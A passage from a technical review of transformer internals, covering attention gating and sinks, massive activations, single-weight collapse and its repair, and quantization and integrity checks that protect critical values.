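$$o'_t=\sigma(W_\theta \hat h_t)\odot o_t,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

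*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with one gate per head, shows why this can replace a sink. If $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$ and $Z$ the sum of the exponentiated scores, then

$$\sigma(u)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z+e^{-u}Z}$$

The gate works like an extra token with a value of zero, whose share of the attention depends on the input. At $u=-3$, this imaginary token receives 95% of the attention.

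Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. The table shows a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters after training on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation, mean over layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One per channel of each head | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
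| On the values instead of the output | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Only between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

Extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. Gating each channel separately adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head adds just 1.6 million. Gates that cannot close below 0.5 leave the sink and most of the spike in place, so the benefit seems to come from being able to shut a head off.

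Gates on the values removed most of the spike but left much of the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers an explanation for how gates can reduce spikes without eliminating the sink. During training, every later token that attends to the sink sends a gradient back through the sink's value vector, and earlier work suggests that this concentration of gradients helps produce massive activations. A gate on the head's output weakens each of these gradients even if the attention weights stay the same.

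Gating also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that gating reduces activation spikes in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depended on the current token's vector lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200, while gates that didn't depend on the input lowered it only to between 1,800 and 1,900.

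Shi and colleagues found that completely removing the attention sink from a trained model lowered its performance, while moderately weakening the sink improved it. This is consistent with the results for gating, because a model trained with gates never comes to depend on the sink.

Several released models use gates. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 has them in the quarter of its layers that use full attention. Qwen3.8-27B runs on the same model code, so it probably does too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a gate for each channel, following Qiu and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss instead gives each head a learned sink score that belongs to no token, as *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes. DeepSeek-V4 has a similar parameter, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial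 attention in that model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that the main evidence for gating covers only models up to 15 billion parameters and contexts up to 128,000 tokens.

Gates also add a small set of parameters that can affect much of the model. In the 15-billion-parameter model with one gate per head, the average gate value was 0.172. Zeroing all 1.6 million gate parameters, about 0.01% of the model, would set every gate to $\sigma(0)=0.5$, roughly tripling the average. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, so the likely damage is unknown.

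### Do smaller spikes prevent collapse?

Nobody seems to have shown that these designs remove single-weight collapse. The comparisons above covered activations, attention and perplexity, but not the effect of zeroing individual weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights of Gemma-2-9B, which normalizes its block outputs, and found no harm. But they chose the weights by size, so the result is only weak evidence that Gemma resists single-weight collapse.

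The closest comparison comes from removing whole experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports a search for super experts in three mixture-of-experts models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the average score on nine tests was 58.0 after two super experts were removed, compared with 66.8 after two ordinary experts were removed from the same layers. The values in OLMoE's residual stream are about 100 times smaller, and removing its strongest candidate changed the score by 0.2 points, within the margin of error. This fits the idea that smaller activations make a model less fragile, but the two models differ in many other ways.

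A direct test would zero candidate weights in two of the 7-billion-parameter models, one with standard normalization and one with the sandwich design. The search for candidates should not rely on activation spikes alone, because that method would find fewer in the sandwich model whether or not critical weights exist there. Gemma-3-12B, for example, hardly needs its massive activations but still depends on a tiny share of its weights.

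### What massive activations may be good for

Removing massive activations might harm a model in ways that perplexity does not measure. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links these activations to a model's ability to withstand small changes that an attacker makes to the input to alter the model's answer.

Their theory covers networks whose hidden units are off on one side of a boundary and on at the other. For an input $x$ and a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance to the boundary is

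$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If $w$ has length 1 and an entry of 0.1 in the channel that dominates $x$, raising that channel's value from 10 to 1,000 increases the input's distance to the boundary from about 1 to about 100. When all the boundaries are far away, a small change to $x$ switches no units, and the network responds to the change like a fixed linear map.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three small models and counted how many boundaries passed close to the input. They also attacked the models and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same, whether or not it was right.

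| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Same prediction under attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classifier (ViT Tiny) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
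| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

In Pythia-1.4B, massive activations and robustness to changed token embeddings also appeared together during training, while the number of nearby boundaries fell.

The zeroing test has the same weakness as earlier ones. It damages a model that has come to depend on these values, and that damage alone may make the model easier to attack. The test therefore can't show how robust a model trained without spikes would be. Attacking the models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, with and without output normalization, would be a fairer test.

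The theory also leaves out attention and normalization. In a pre-norm model, normalization limits how far a spike can push the input away from a boundary, but it might also protect the token by dividing the whole vector, including any disturbance in the other channels, by a large number (about 46 for the first token of Llama-2-7B). That would help only tokens with spikes. Pythia has spikes on every token, but Llama 2 does not, and Fahradyan and colleagues did not test Llama 2.

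### Repair by fine-tuning

A collapsed model may still retain what it learned. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT-base's outlier gains and biases before fine-tuning, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. On sentence similarity, the loss was 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when they did so after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning can hardly have restored the gains themselves on that task. With about 5,700 training pairs, a batch size of 64 and four passes over the data, it took roughly 360 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. If the optimizer was Adam, as is usual for BERT, a parameter could move by about

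$$360\times0.00005=0.018$$

which is small compared with a typical gain of 0.85. Other parameters must have compensated for the missing channels.

This recovery is still only weak evidence that the ability remained in the model after the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well, so the model may have relearned some of the ability from the training examples.

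### Repair with a one-row patch

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B gives better evidence, because the repair was too small to teach the model much. A researcher zeroed one of the model's two super weights, the one at row 1764, column 1710 of the layer 1 down-projection. Given the prompt "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model answered "the ocean" and began to repeat itself.

The researcher then froze the whole model and trained a single vector to add to row 1764. The vector has 8,192 numbers, equal to 0.0006% of the model's parameter count. Training took 400 steps on a laptop, with two texts per step, and pushed the damaged model's predictions towards those of the intact one.

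| OLMo-1B | Loss per token (nats) | Perplexity | KL divergence from intact model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intact | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0 |
| One super weight zeroed | 7.97 | 2,884 | 5.03 |
| With the patch | 3.23 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

The patch recovered 93% of the lost performance, measured by loss per token. Perplexity remained 45% higher than in the intact model, but the repetition stopped and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

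The patch's cosine similarity to the original row was only 0.13, and its norm was almost three times as large, so it did not simply restore the deleted weight. Keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries made the repair much worse, which means the repair relied on many small contributions.

The algebra of the down-projection explains how this can work. Let $x$ be the vector of hidden units for the first token, and $w$ the deleted weight in column $k$. Without this weight, channel 1764 lacks the amount $w\,x_k$. A patch $\Delta$ supplies it whenever

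$$\Delta\cdot x = w\,x_k$$

This is one equation with 8,192 unknowns, so many patches satisfy it. A good patch must also write suitable amounts for the other tokens, which narrows the choice, but it need not resemble the deleted weight. The model's other super weight, in the same row, was still intact, and the patch could also have used that weight's hidden unit.

The intact model's predictions guided the training, but 8,192 numbers and 800 texts could hardly have taught a model English grammar and geography. Most of that ability must still have been stored in the other 1.28 billion parameters, and the deletion had blocked the model from using it. The experiment covers one weight in one model and uses a small evaluation text, so the 93% may not hold elsewhere. If the original weights are available, copying back the deleted value is easier and repairs the model completely.

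### Keeping critical values exact in compression

Quantization can do damage in a less obvious way, because an extreme value makes the rounding of all the others coarser. Yu and colleagues used a simple scheme in which the distance between neighbouring values at $N$ bits is

$$\frac{\max-\min}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

When numbers between −1 and 1 are stored in 8 bits, the available values are 0.016 apart. If the same set also includes 1,000, the gap grows to 7.9, and all the ordinary numbers round to the same value.

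Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the massive activation with the median before rounding, then restored the original in 16-bit form. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text. SmoothQuant is an established method that needs sample data to rescale every channel.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit, plain rounding | 8-bit, activation restored | 8-bit, SmoothQuant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
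| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 5.13 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | not reported |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | not reported |

Treating one activation separately achieved 71–83% of SmoothQuant's improvement in the Llama models. It barely helped Mistral-7B, perhaps because that model's normalization gains already shrink the activation spike. Plain rounding did not make any of these models collapse, so in 8-bit models this precaution mainly improves quality.

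One method for 4-bit weights clips the extreme weights, rounds, and then restores only the super weight. With this method, accuracy fell more slowly as the blocks of weights that share one scale grew larger. Two widely used compression methods protect super weights without a separate step to identify them. AWQ multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, and SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights, including the super weights, in 16-bit form.

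### Limits on gain updates

Limiting how far training can move each gain seems sensible, since one gain acts on thousands of weights, but there is little evidence for any particular limit. LayerNorm tuning in BERT worked best at high learning rates, so a strict limit could prevent useful learning. In test-time adaptation, restoring the original gains and biases worked better than limiting the gradients.

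A saved copy of the gains is therefore more useful than a fixed limit. All of Llama-2-7B's gains take up about half a megabyte in 16-bit form. After any training run, developers can restore the old gains in the new model and measure how much of the functional change disappears.

### Checks after a small update

A tiny update needs as broad a check as a large one, and no single measure is enough. Multiple-choice accuracy can miss a collapse that shows up in perplexity, as in OLMo-7B. Perplexity can also miss damage. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removing one expert from DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76 but lowered the score on the nine tests by 5.2 points. A check should therefore include perplexity or KL divergence on varied text, accuracy on several tasks, and long answers written by the model.

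Kovaleva and colleagues also recommend storing a checksum of the model file in a secure place and comparing it with the deployed file's checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. This check does not detect memory faults that occur after the file is loaded, so a model that runs for months also needs its outputs tested periodically.
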